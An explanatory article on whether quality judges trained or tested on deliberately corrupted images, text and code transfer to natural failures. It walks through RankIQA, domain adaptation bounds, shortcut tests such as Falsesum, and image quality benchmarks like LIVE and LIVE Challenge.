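# Do synthetic corruptions predict real failures when training AI quality judges?

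## What a corruption-trained judge is

A quality judge is a model that scores, ranks or flags outputs from sources such as cameras, programmers or other models. Examples include image quality models, error detectors, critics that comment on code, reward models (judges whose scores train or select another model's outputs) and chat models asked to grade. Training a judge requires labeled examples of bad output, and an easy way to get them is to corrupt good output on purpose.

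If you blur a sharp photograph at five strengths, you know how the five copies rank in quality without asking anyone. Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2020), in *DeepFL-IQA*, built the KADID-10k image collection this way, applying 25 distortions at five strengths each to 81 clean pictures to make 10,125 images. For Gaussian blur, the filter widths are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The mildest leaves the picture practically unchanged, and the strongest removes fine detail. Lin and colleagues also had people rate the images, so we can check the presumed order. Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, averaged the ratings over all 25 distortions and found that the average fell at every step, from 4.08 out of 5 at the mildest level to 2.01 at the strongest.

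The order held for 22 of the 25 distortions when each was considered separately. The rating for colour shift rose very slightly at the last step. Viewers rated sharpening and contrast change more favourably at mild to moderate strengths and disliked them only at higher strengths. Some distortions are therefore improvements at lower strengths, where a label based only on the setting will be wrong.

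The same method has also been used on text and code. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, took true sentences from news articles and swapped a name, a number or a pronoun, or inserted a "not". In one of their examples, the Charlton football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". For code, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, used a program to insert small bugs, such as a wrong variable, two swapped arguments, or a "not equal" where "greater or equal" belongs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert bugs by hand into code that ChatGPT had written, and to write down what they had broken.

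Corrupting reasoning takes more care, since a changed step may still be valid. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) started from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover had verified, falsified one step, and recomputed everything after it from the false result. For most error types, they then discarded the example if the changed step could be derived from what came before. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) used corrupted solutions to test judges rather than to train them. They prompted a language model to put a plausible error in the middle of a correct solution. A stylistic trace of the edit could let a judge score well without checking the mathematics, so they reviewed 200 of the results by hand and found that tone and formatting were preserved in 98%.

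In all these cases the damage is a synthetic corruption, meaning that somebody deliberately added it to a good example and so knows its kind and often its severity. A bug that a contractor typed by hand is also synthetic, however realistic it looks. A natural failure is a defect that nobody planted, in a photograph or in a model's ordinary output. Image researchers call natural failures in photographs authentic distortions; blur from camera shake in low light is a typical one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Synthetic Data for Opinion-free Blind Image Quality Assessment*, point out that a synthetic distortion usually covers the whole frame evenly, while an authentic one is often uneven and mixed with others. Wang (2023), in *Blind Image Quality Assessment*, adds that authentic distortions can enter at several stages, from capture through compression to later processing.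 Lin and colleagues tried to make synthetic distortions more like authentic ones by including lens blur and motion blur, which imitate missed focus and a shaking hand.

Transfer is how well a judge trained or tested on synthetic corruptions does on natural failures.

### How graded copies train a judge

*RankIQA* (Liu, van de Weijer and Bagdanov, 2017) turned the blur example into a full training procedure. Deep networks need many examples, and the collections of human-rated images were too small.

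They started with unrated photographs, 4,744 in the main runs, and made distorted copies at a range of intensities. They kept only the order of the intensities, not the exact values. Two images can be paired only if they have the same kind of distortion at different intensities. Heavy blur can't be paired with moderate noise, for example, because the settings aren't enough to tell which looks worse.

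Next comes the ranking loss. The network turns an image $x$ into a single number $f(x)$, which should be high for good images. Call the better image of a pair $x_1$ and the worse one $x_2$. The loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; f(x_2) - f(x_1) + \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a margin, the lead that the better image ought to have. Suppose the margin is 1. If the better image scores 3.0 and the worse 1.5, the sum inside the brackets is −0.5, the loss is zero and the network stays as it is. If the better image scores 2.0, the order is right but the lead too small, and the loss is 0.5. If the scores are the wrong way round, 1.5 for the better image and 2.0 for the worse, the loss is 1.5. Whenever the loss is above zero, training nudges the better image's score up and the worse one's down.

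The standard set-up for this is a Siamese network, two copies of one network with shared weights, each of which takes one image of the pair. Liu and colleagues noticed that this repeats work because the same image appears in many pairs. Five graded copies of a photograph make ten pairs, which need twenty passes through the network. They instead passed each image through once and then compared the outputs, which needs only five passes.

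At this point the network can order images within one kind of distortion, but its scores have no common scale, and it has never been trained to compare blur with noise. Human ratings enter only in the last step, when the network is fine-tuned on a small set of rated images. For this step, Liu and colleagues dropped the ranking loss and trained one branch of the network to minimise the squared difference between its score and the human score.

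Kryściński and colleagues built a corruption-trained judge that gives a verdict of consistent or inconsistent. It therefore also needs examples of sentences that have changed but are still true, which they made by machine-translating sentences into another language and back. Allamanis and colleagues train two models together. One learns to find and repair bugs, and the other learns to choose the bugs that are hardest for the first. In both methods, as in RankIQA, the label comes from whatever made the corruption.

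### Why researchers do this

Researchers train judges on synthetic corruptions mostly because human labels are expensive. For KADID-10k, Lin and colleagues collected 30 ratings per image, about 300,000 in all, from 2,209 crowd workers. They also produced 700,000 distorted images without human ratings, which they labelled using eleven existing quality formulas. Human labels are even harder to get for text. Kryściński and colleagues call large-scale human annotation prohibitively expensive, and when they tried crowdsourcing, the annotators agreed too little for the labels to be useful. Contractors hired by McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code.

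Natural failures can also be hard to come by. McAleese and colleagues note that many model-written answers contain no severe bug, so reviewing them teaches a critic little. When an answer does contain one, the human reviewer may miss it too, and then nobody can tell whether a critic that found nothing was right. A planted bug comes with an answer key. (Rarity is not the trouble everywhere. Kryściński and colleagues cite studies in which up to 30% of machine-written summaries contained factual inconsistencies. There the scarce thing is a reliable label.)

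Synthetic corruptions also give more control over the mix of defects. Real-world collections have many common defects and few rare ones, whereas a synthetic collection can hold equal numbers of each. Severity is adjustable too. Lin and colleagues tuned their settings by eye on a few images so that each step would look about equally large. I would not rely on adjustable severity outside images, because a corruption such as a swapped name has no obvious strength. McAleese and colleagues came closest for code when they told their contractors to check that an existing critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. That measures how hard a bug is to find, not how much harm it does.

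### How to score a judge

For images, the usual measure of quality is the mean opinion score, the average rating that human viewers give an item, but collections differ in how they measure it. Raters for KADID-10k saw the clean picture beside the distorted one and marked how annoying the difference was. Raters for LIVE Challenge, a set of 1,162 phone and camera photographs with authentic distortions, saw one picture at a time and marked its quality. The scales also differ, running from 0 to 1 in one collection and from 0 to 100 in another. In *Learning to Blindly Assess Image Quality in the Laboratory and Wild*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2019) rescaled the scores from six collections to 0–100 and found that images with roughly equal scores looked very different in quality.

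Partly for this reason, researchers usually compare orders. The Spearman rank correlation coefficient, SRCC, measures how closely a judge's order matches the human one. Rank the $N$ items by human score, rank them again by the judge's score, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each item, and compute

$$\text{SRCC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Here are five photographs with invented scores.

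| Photograph | Human score | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.9 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.1 | 3 | 0.52 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2.4 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1.5 | 5 | 0.35 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and $N(N^2-1)$ is 5 × 24 = 120, so SRCC is 1 − (6 × 4)/120 = 0.8. The judge swapped two pairs of neighbours and ranked the remaining item correctly. An SRCC of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. The different units of the two score columns don't affect the result.

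If the judge gets A to D in the right order but puts E, the worst photograph, at the top, the squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16, which sum to 20, and SRCC drops to 0. The drop is this large because there are only five items. The same mistake among a thousand items would barely lower the score, so a high SRCC doesn't rule out rare, serious failures.

A judge's score also depends on whether kinds of corruption are tested separately or together. Liu and colleagues tested their network on TID2013, a collection with 24 kinds of synthetic distortion. After ranking training alone, it scored above 0.9 on each of four kinds but only 0.623 on all 24 together, because it had never learned to compare across kinds. Fine-tuning on human ratings raised the combined score to 0.780. The same network without the ranking stage scored 0.612.

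SRCC suits judges that give graded scores. For a judge that outputs only "error" or "no error", researchers report accuracy, recall (the share of errors it finds), or F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of its "error" verdicts that are correct).

Judges also differ in what information they receive. A full-reference judge receives the clean original along with the damaged copy and measures the difference. A reduced-reference judge receives some information about the original. A no-reference judge, also called blind, receives only the image it is scoring, which makes the task harder. Synthetic corruptions are made from clean originals, but a photograph that came out of the camera blurred has no clean original, so only a no-reference judge can score it. The image results on transfer concern judges of this kind. Text and code are in much the same position. For example, a judge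 of summaries has the source article but no correct version of the summary to compare with the one it is checking.

### Three questions about transfer

People who ask whether synthetic corruptions "work" may be asking any of three things.

The training question is whether training on corruptions produces a judge that works on natural failures. The answer depends on the alternative. A corruption-trained judge may be better than no judge at all but worse than the same network trained on a modest number of labelled natural failures.

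Or they may already have a judge and want to know whether its score on corruptions predicts its score on natural failures. This question matters most to someone who has no labelled natural failures and must decide how far to trust the judge. It also applies to judges that were never trained on corruptions.

The ranking question is whether corruptions put several judges in the right order, which is a weaker requirement than predicting their scores on natural failures. If three judges score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on corruptions and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 on natural failures, the corruption scores are far too high but still identify the best judge. If the scores on natural failures were instead 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the same test would select the worst judge.

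Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. In a cross-database test, researchers train a judge on some collections and test it on others without retraining. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained on two collections and tested on four. This addresses the training question directly, but the collections also differ in subject matter and rating method, so a drop in score can have several causes. Experiments that change only the training data are better at isolating the cause. Answering the prediction and ranking questions requires running the same judges on both planted and natural errors, preferably with many judges, since three will fall into the same order by chance one time in six. How the natural errors were collected also matters. McAleese and colleagues used natural bugs that a human rater had already caught, which makes them easier to spot than the planted ones. Theory can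 state conditions under which transfer should hold, but its conclusions are reliable only if those conditions are met. Other experiments train or select outputs to score well with the judge, because a judge that does well on ordinary failures may still do badly on outputs optimised against it.

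## What theory says about transfer

Machine-learning researchers study transfer under the name domain adaptation. A model learns from labelled examples in one setting, the source domain, and must then work in another, the target domain, where labels are scarce or missing. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user. For a corruption-trained judge, the source domain is the set of corrupted and good examples it was trained on. The target domain is the judge's real workload, a mixture of good outputs and natural failures.

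### The domain adaptation bound

Take a judge $h$ that calls each item good or faulty. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the share of source items it gets wrong and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the share of target items. Ben-David and colleagues consider a whole class of judges, for instance every judge that a given network could become through training, and prove that each judge in the class satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

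The full theorem has one more term, which covers the sampling error in estimating $d$ and shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the easy part, since anyone can measure it on corruptions held back from training.

Half the distance $d(S,T)$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of judges in the class, between how often the two judges disagree on source items and how often they disagree on target items. If two judges disagree on 5% of source items and 40% of target items, then $\tfrac12 d$ is at least 0.35. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. If the classifier can only guess, the estimate is 0. If it errs on 10% of each kind, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, which would add 0.8 to the bound. This procedure actually estimates a simpler distance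 that is never larger than the one in the theorem, so it can make two domains look closer than they are.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best joint judge, the one in the class with the smallest sum of source error and target error. When $\lambda$ is large, no judge in the class does well on both domains, so a good score on corruptions is no reason to expect a good score on natural failures. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of it would not need to transfer a judge.

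The proof compares $h$ with the best joint judge, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most its source error, plus $\tfrac12 d$, plus the source and target errors of $h^*$, which sum to $\lambda$.

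### What a designer of corruptions can change

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Synthetic-to-Authentic Gap*, brought a version of the bound for several sources into image quality research. Each of $k$ distortion types becomes a source domain $S_i$ with its own weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to 1:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\left(\varepsilon_{S_i}(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S_i,T)\right) + \lambda_\alpha + \text{sampling term}$$

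Here $\lambda_\alpha$ is the error of the best joint judge on the target and the weighted mixture of sources. This version also covers judges that give a score between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues argue that training can push the source errors close to zero, that more examples shrink the sampling term, and that $\lambda_\alpha$ doesn't depend on which judge training produces. The remaining term is the distance between source and target. To reduce it, their method, DGQA, keeps only the distortion types that most resemble the target photographs. They assume that source and target pictures show the same kinds of content, so that they can isolate the effect of distortion.

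Their treatment of $\lambda_\alpha$ is too quick. $\lambda_\alpha$ doesn't depend on the judge, but it does depend on the corruptions and their labels, both of which the designer chooses. Viewers of KADID-10k liked mild sharpening, so a designer who labels mildly sharpened copies as damaged creates a source domain whose correct answers contradict the target's, and no judge can be right on both. Better labels would lower $\lambda_\alpha$. The choice of network matters too. A more flexible class of judges contains better candidates for $h^*$, which lowers $\lambda$, but also more pairs that might disagree, which raises $d$.

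Measuring each distortion type's distance separately can also mislead. Suppose half of the natural failures are blur and half are noise, and synthetic blur and noise imitate them perfectly. Blur alone is then far from the target ($\tfrac12 d$ = 0.5), and so is noise alone, but an even mixture of the two is at distance zero. Ben-David and colleagues prove a second multi-source bound that uses the mixture's distance from the target, and note that it can be much tighter for this reason. A corruption that is far from the target on its own may still cover failures that no other corruption covers.

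Another way to shrink the distance is to leave the corruptions alone and train the network's internal features until synthetic and natural items look alike. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in which this backfires. Source items are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target items are numbers spread evenly between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for anything between −½ and 1½ and 0 for the rest, so one simple judge is perfect on both. Adding 1 to every source item and subtracting 1 from every target item spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the distance zero. But the items with label 1 are now those above ½ in the source and those below ½ in the target. Any answer a judge gives at a point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its two errors always add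 up to 1, and $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1.

### A large bound does not predict failure

The theorem gives an upper bound on the target error, but the actual error may be far lower, and in practice the bound is often too loose to serve as an estimate. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. For judges trained on book or DVD reviews, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. They write that their plotted bounds are "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error". However, more distant sources did give higher target error, so the distances were still informative about how the sources ranked.

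The bounds are worse for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 published bounds. Twenty-two contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even under favourable assumptions, and none of the 25 papers had computed its whole bound. They then computed four bounds on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays. All four came out above 1, so they guaranteed nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Some became tight when the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point of the analysis. Even then, they had to assume that an item's correct label never changes between domains and that everything that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. People who design synthetic corruptions can rarely promise that the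 second assumption holds.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows most clearly how little the terms of the bound may tell us about the real error. Suppose items lie on a line from 0 to 1, and a judge chooses a cut-off and calls everything below it good. In the source, items are spread evenly along the line, and all are good except those between 0.97 and 0.99. The best cut-off is 0.97, which is wrong only about the last 1% of items. Now suppose the target contains only items between 0.99 and 1. The judge calls them all faulty, so its real error is 1 if they are all good and 0 if they are all faulty. Yet $\tfrac12 d$ is 0.99 in both cases, and $\lambda$ is 0.02 if the items are good and 0.01 if they are faulty, so the bound is about 1 in both.

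A common remedy, reweighting, gives more weight to the source items that resemble the target. Here it would put the weight on the last 1% of the source, where everything is good, and move the cut-off to 1. That fixes the first case completely but ruins the second, and the learner can't distinguish the two cases because its data are identical in both. The same paper proves that without target labels, neither a small distance nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own to guarantee success, so both have to be small.

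Transfer can also work well across a large distance. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example that fits corruptions nicely if the number on the line stands for severity. The judge should flag anything above ½. Natural damage runs evenly from 0 to 1, while the synthetic damage is exaggerated and runs evenly from 0 to 2. A judge with its cut-off at 0.6 errs on 5% of synthetic items and 10% of natural ones. A judge with its cut-off anywhere in the natural range errs exactly twice as often on natural items, so as more corruptions teach it the right cut-off, both errors go to zero. Yet $\tfrac12 d$ stays at 0.5 forever, because judges with cut-offs at 0 and 1 disagree about every natural item and only half of the synthetic ones. (Hanneke and Kpotufe use a narrower distance, which comes to a quarter.)

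They instead propose measuring how fast the target error falls as the source error falls. A transfer exponent $\rho$ means that the target error, raised to the power $\rho$, is at most a constant times the source error. Both errors are measured as the excess over the best judge in the class. With $\rho = 1$, the two fall in proportion. With $\rho = 2$ and a constant of 1, an excess error of 0.01 on corruptions still allows an excess error of 0.1 on natural failures. The exponent can also drop below 1, in which case a judge learns faster from source data than from target data. This happens when the source has more items near the boundary between good and faulty, or cleaner labels. This is the best theoretical argument for synthetic corruptions, since a designer can supply both. However, the analysis mostly assumes that the best judge for the source is also a best judge for the target.

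If some labelled target items are available, theory also suggests when to stop using corruptions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied a learner that minimises a weighted sum of source and target error, and worked out which weights make the error bound smallest. Past a certain number of target items, the best weight on the source is zero, however much source data there is. With values close to those in their review experiment, that number was about 3,130. It was calculated for simple linear classifiers and would be different for a modern judge, but the same reasoning applies. If corruptions differ from natural failures, training on them leaves an error that more corruptions can't remove, and with enough target data, training on that data alone gives a lower error.

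### Three causes of failure

The distance term combines problems that need different fixes. For example, a hypothetical judge that looks for errors in summaries might find 95% of errors of the types covered by its training corruptions, such as swapped names, but 55% of errors of all other types.

| Test set | Share of errors of covered types | Recall, covered types | Recall, other types | Overall recall |
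|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 95% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Natural, different mix | 40% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Natural, different mix and different look | 40% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The fall from 0.93 to 0.71 comes entirely from the mix of error types. The judge is as good at each type as before, but natural errors are more often of the types it handles badly. Reweighting can correct the test score. If 60% of natural errors are of other types and only 5% of synthetic ones are, each synthetic error of those types should count 12 times, and the corrected score is 0.71. The correction is noisy because only 50 of 1,000 synthetic errors belong to the other types, so the corrected score has a standard error of about 0.04. Reweighting would be impossible if the synthetic set had no errors of those types.

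Finding the natural mix also requires collecting natural errors and sorting them by type. With 100 natural errors, it is simpler to run the judge on them. That measures natural recall directly, with a standard error of about 0.05, and doesn't depend on each type of error looking the same in the synthetic and natural sets.

In the last row, synthetic and natural errors of the same type look different. A corruption may swap in a random name from elsewhere in the article, whereas a summariser that mixes up two people tends to pick the one who fits the sentence. Recall on natural name swaps drops to 0.75, and overall recall to 0.63. Reweighting by type would still give an estimate of 0.71, because every synthetic name swap is the easier kind to detect, whatever its weight. The designer has to make different corruptions or collect natural errors.

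The third cause is the base rate, the share of items that are faulty. A change in the base rate can make a judge less useful even when the errors themselves stay the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of faulty items and 10% of good ones. Corruption data are often balanced, because each good example yields one damaged copy. In a balanced set of 1,000 items, the judge flags 450 faulty items and 50 good ones, a precision of 0.90. If only 14% of the items are faulty, it flags 126 of the 140 faulty items and 86 of the 860 good ones, and precision falls to 126/212, or 0.59. Restoring precision to 0.90 at the same recall would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6%.

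A difference in base rates is the easiest cause to handle, because anyone who knows the natural base rate can calculate its effect in advance and set a stricter threshold. But it makes aligning the features harmful. If synthetic and natural items look exactly alike to the judge, it flags the same share of each. A judge with no errors on balanced corruptions therefore flags half of the natural items, and if only 14% of those are faulty, at least 36% of all natural items are false alarms. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result: when base rates differ, a method that aligns the features and reduces source error will necessarily make errors on the target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes such methods as fundamentally flawed in that situation.

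The causes also combine. If 14% of 1,000 items are faulty, a judge with a recall of 0.63 and a false-alarm rate of 10% finds 88 of the 140 errors, and about half of its alarms are false. On a test set with equal numbers of corrupted and clean items, the same judge would have shown a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.90.

### Shortcuts

A judge may learn to recognise the editing procedure instead of the defects. If a program makes every faulty example and leaves some trace, such as an odd word order or a name that doesn't suit its sentence, a judge that detects the trace will do well on every corruption made the same way. But this won't help it with natural failures, which lack the trace.

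The distance term does reflect this problem. A judge that detects only the trace and one that detects only the defect agree on every corruption and disagree on every natural failure. If half the target items are faulty, that pair alone makes $\tfrac12 d$ at least 0.5. But both judges score perfectly on corruptions, so testing on held-out corruptions can't distinguish them.

One test is to hide information that the judge should need. A summary is consistent or inconsistent only in relation to its source article, so a judge that can separate the two classes without seeing the article must be using something else. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained models on the summaries alone from three datasets. The first is the training data that Kryściński and colleagues made with rule-based edits. The second is DocNLI, in which a language model replaced words and sentences in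 news summaries. The third is their own dataset, Falsesum, in which a language model fills gaps in a human-written summary with wrong material, either taken from elsewhere in the article or invented. They designed Falsesum so that true and false summaries would match in style, length and vocabulary.

| Accuracy without the article (%) | Rule-based edits | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner class | 50.84 | 53.55 | 50.00 |
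| Simple bag-of-words model | 60.36 | 70.38 | 56.13 |
| Recurrent network | 68.26 | 73.04 | 57.62 |
| RoBERTa, a pretrained language model | 82.15 | 78.46 | 69.38 |

On the rule-based data, RoBERTa could tell 82% of the time whether a summary agreed with its article without seeing the article. Falsesum cut that to 69%, which is better but still well above chance.

A high score on this test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a judge with access to the article uses it. The models also pick up on more than editing traces. "Charlton coach Bordeaux" sounds wrong to anyone who knows that Bordeaux is a city, and a judge that uses such knowledge will sometimes catch natural errors too. Utama and colleagues describe the hidden-source models as relying on plausibility or on surface features, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. A generator that writes natural, plausible errors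 will also sometimes write true sentences by mistake. When Utama and colleagues checked 200 of Falsesum's intended errors by hand, only 86% of those drawn from the article and 81% of the invented ones were inconsistent with the article.

The test can't be applied to photographs, because a blind judge isn't given a source that could be hidden. The evidence for shortcuts there comes from the features a network learns. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Syn-to-Real IQA*, plotted the features of a network trained on KADID-10k. Low-quality images clustered by distortion type, and high-quality images clustered by the clean picture they came from. Networks trained on authentic photographs showed a smoother spread. The clusters suggest that the network had partly learned to recognise distortions and pictures, though a plot of features can't prove what the final score depends on.

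### Originals and copies

The same group, which had earlier proposed DGQA, traced the clumps to the way synthetic collections are built: few originals, and many copies of each. Their new method, SynDR-IQA, adds originals and removes copies, and they support both steps with a bound. The data consist of $m$ clusters. Each has one independent draw from the true distribution of images and scores, plus $k_i - 1$ near-copies of it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between a judge's true error $R$ and its error on the training data $R_{\text{emp}}$ satisfies

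$$|R - R_{\text{emp}}| \le 2\,\text{Rad}_m + \left(\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{\eta/8}\right)\sqrt{L/m} + \frac{2L}{3m}$$

where $L$ is the natural logarithm of $2/\delta$ and $\eta$ is the average of $1/k_i$ over the $m$ clusters.

$\text{Rad}_m$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class of judges could fit random labels on $m$ examples. Every term contains $m$, the number of originals, but the number of copies appears only in $\eta$.

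KADID-10k has 81 originals with 125 distorted copies each. With $\delta$ set to 0.05 and the Rademacher term left out, the rest of the bound is 0.34 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. With one image per original it would be 0.41, so the 124 extra copies of each picture lower it by 0.07. Doubling the originals to 162 lowers it from 0.34 to 0.23. By this calculation, 81 new photographs reduce the bound more than the roughly 10,000 extra copies do, which fits the intuition that a judge learns little from the 125th version of one picture.

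The bound doesn't support the other step, removing copies. Li and colleagues call $\eta$ "redundancy heterogeneity" and write that surplus copies raise it and thinning out crowded clusters lowers it. But $\eta$ is the average of $1/k$, so it rises when $k$, the number of copies per original, falls. Cutting KADID-10k from 125 copies per original to about 62 raises $\eta$ from 0.008 to 0.016 and makes the bound slightly worse.

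They are right that balancing the clusters lowers $\eta$ when the total number of images stays fixed. For example, $\eta$ is 0.0133 for clusters of 50 and 150 images and 0.0100 for two clusters of 100. But the algorithm only deletes images, halving every cluster of more than 40. Clusters of 50 and 150 therefore become 25 and 75, and $\eta$ rises to 0.0267.

The proof is also shaky here. It bounds the variance within a cluster by treating the copies as independent draws, but the next step relies on their high correlation to justify an approximation. It also averages over clusters as if each counted equally, whereas the training error counts every image, so big clusters dominate. That dominance would be a sensible reason to thin out big clusters, and a bound that accounted for it might justify doing so. Removing copies did help a little in the group's experiments.

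The larger difficulty for transfer is that the bound assumes the $m$ originals and their scores come from the true distribution. If that distribution is the photographs people actually take, with their camera shake and poor light, then a filtered copy of a clean picture is not a draw from it, and whether such copies can replace real draws is the question in dispute. Taken literally, the bound implies that a judge trained on enough artificially blurred photographs will do as well on camera shake as on the blur it trained on, because for ordinary classes of judges the right-hand side goes to zero as $m$ grows. To cover natural failures, the bound would also need the distance and $\lambda$ from the domain adaptation bound. Adding more originals with the same 25 filters would not remove the difference between filter and camera.

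## Tests of image quality models outside their training distortions

For years, researchers trained and tested blind image quality models on the same few collections of synthetic distortions. The best known is LIVE, released in 2005 by the Laboratory for Image and Video Engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. It contains 779 damaged copies of 29 clean pictures, made with five types of distortion: JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, Gaussian blur, white noise, and errors from a fading wireless signal. Viewers rated the images in a laboratory on two 21-inch monitors, and the published scores measure how much worse each copy looked than its original.

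Models soon did very well on LIVE. BRISQUE, a widely used model from 2012, reached an SRCC of 0.94 on LIVE images that it hadn't trained on. But those images contained the same five kinds of distortion as its training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well it judges ordinary photographs.

In *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015) built LIVE Challenge, a set of 1,162 photographs, most of them taken by casual users with many different phones and tablets. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the pictures by moving a slider between "bad" and "excellent". Each worker rated 50 pictures and earned 30 cents. More than 8,100 people gave over 350,000 ratings, about 175 per photograph.

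Crowd workers may click at random, so each person saw five pictures twice. Ghadiyaram and Bovik rejected anyone whose two ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100 on at least three of the five. Another five pictures came from an earlier laboratory study, and the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.985 with the laboratory's. When Ghadiyaram and Bovik randomly split each picture's raters into two halves, the halves' average scores correlated at 0.99. Noise in the human scores therefore can't explain why a model does badly on LIVE Challenge.

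In a separate study, viewers labeled the main distortion in each photograph as blurry, grainy, overexposed, underexposed or none. They all agreed on some photographs, but split evenly between two answers on others and three ways on still others. Many photographs have no single correct label, unlike the images in LIVE, each of which had one kind of distortion added deliberately.

### The 2016 transfer test

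The first clear measurement of transfer came a year later. *Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features* (Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2016) compared five models, including FRIQUEE, which it introduced. Each model computes a fixed set of statistics from an image, and a regression learns how those statistics relate to human scores. This makes it easy to retrain a model on other images without changing the statistics it computes.

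The table gives three SRCC figures for each model. The third is the median from 50 repeats of training on a random 80% of LIVE Challenge and testing on the rest. The last two columns give differences between these figures.

| Model | Trained and tested on LIVE | Trained on LIVE, tested on LIVE Challenge | Trained and tested on LIVE Challenge | Drop from harder material | Drop from failed transfer |
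|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DIIVINE | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BLIINDS-II | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| C-DIIVINE | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| FRIQUEE | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Training on synthetic distortions explains only part of BRISQUE's fall from 0.94 to 0.27. BRISQUE reaches just 0.58 even when it trains on the same kind of photographs it is tested on. So about half of the fall, 0.36, would have happened anyway, because these photographs are harder for its features. The other 0.31 comes from training on LIVE instead. For BLIINDS-II, the harder photographs account for nearly two thirds of the fall.

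"Harder" here means harder for these particular features. A neural network from 2019 scored 0.825 on LIVE Challenge without training on any of it, so the photographs do contain the information a judge needs. The split is also rough, because a 0.1 difference in SRCC doesn't mean the same thing at every point on the scale.

All five models did better after training on photographs than after training on LIVE. They scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on LIVE's synthetic distortions but anywhere between 0.13 and 0.63 on photographs, so their LIVE scores were useless for estimating real performance.

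Five models trained on LIVE rank in almost the same order on LIVE Challenge as on LIVE. The unrounded LIVE scores put FRIQUEE first, then C-DIIVINE, BRISQUE, DIIVINE and BLIINDS-II, and only BRISQUE and DIIVINE change places on LIVE Challenge. The SRCC between the two orders is 0.9, and five models would agree that well by chance only about 4% of the time. The evidence is still thin, because Bovik co-authored all five models and some of them share features. FRIQUEE's lead over BRISQUE on LIVE was also only 0.008, while FRIQUEE's score had a standard deviation of 0.025 across random splits.

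### Why FRIQUEE lost so little

The older models rest on a regularity in clean photographs. Take the brightness $L$ of each pixel, subtract the average brightness $\mu$ of its neighbourhood, and divide by the local contrast $\sigma$ (plus 1, to avoid dividing by zero):

$$\text{normalised brightness} = \frac{L-\mu}{\sigma+1}$$

In a clean photograph, a histogram of these values is close to a bell curve, whatever the picture shows. Damage changes the histogram's shape, which a single number can describe. This number is 2 for an exact bell curve, lower when the peak is sharper and the tails longer, and higher when the top is flatter.

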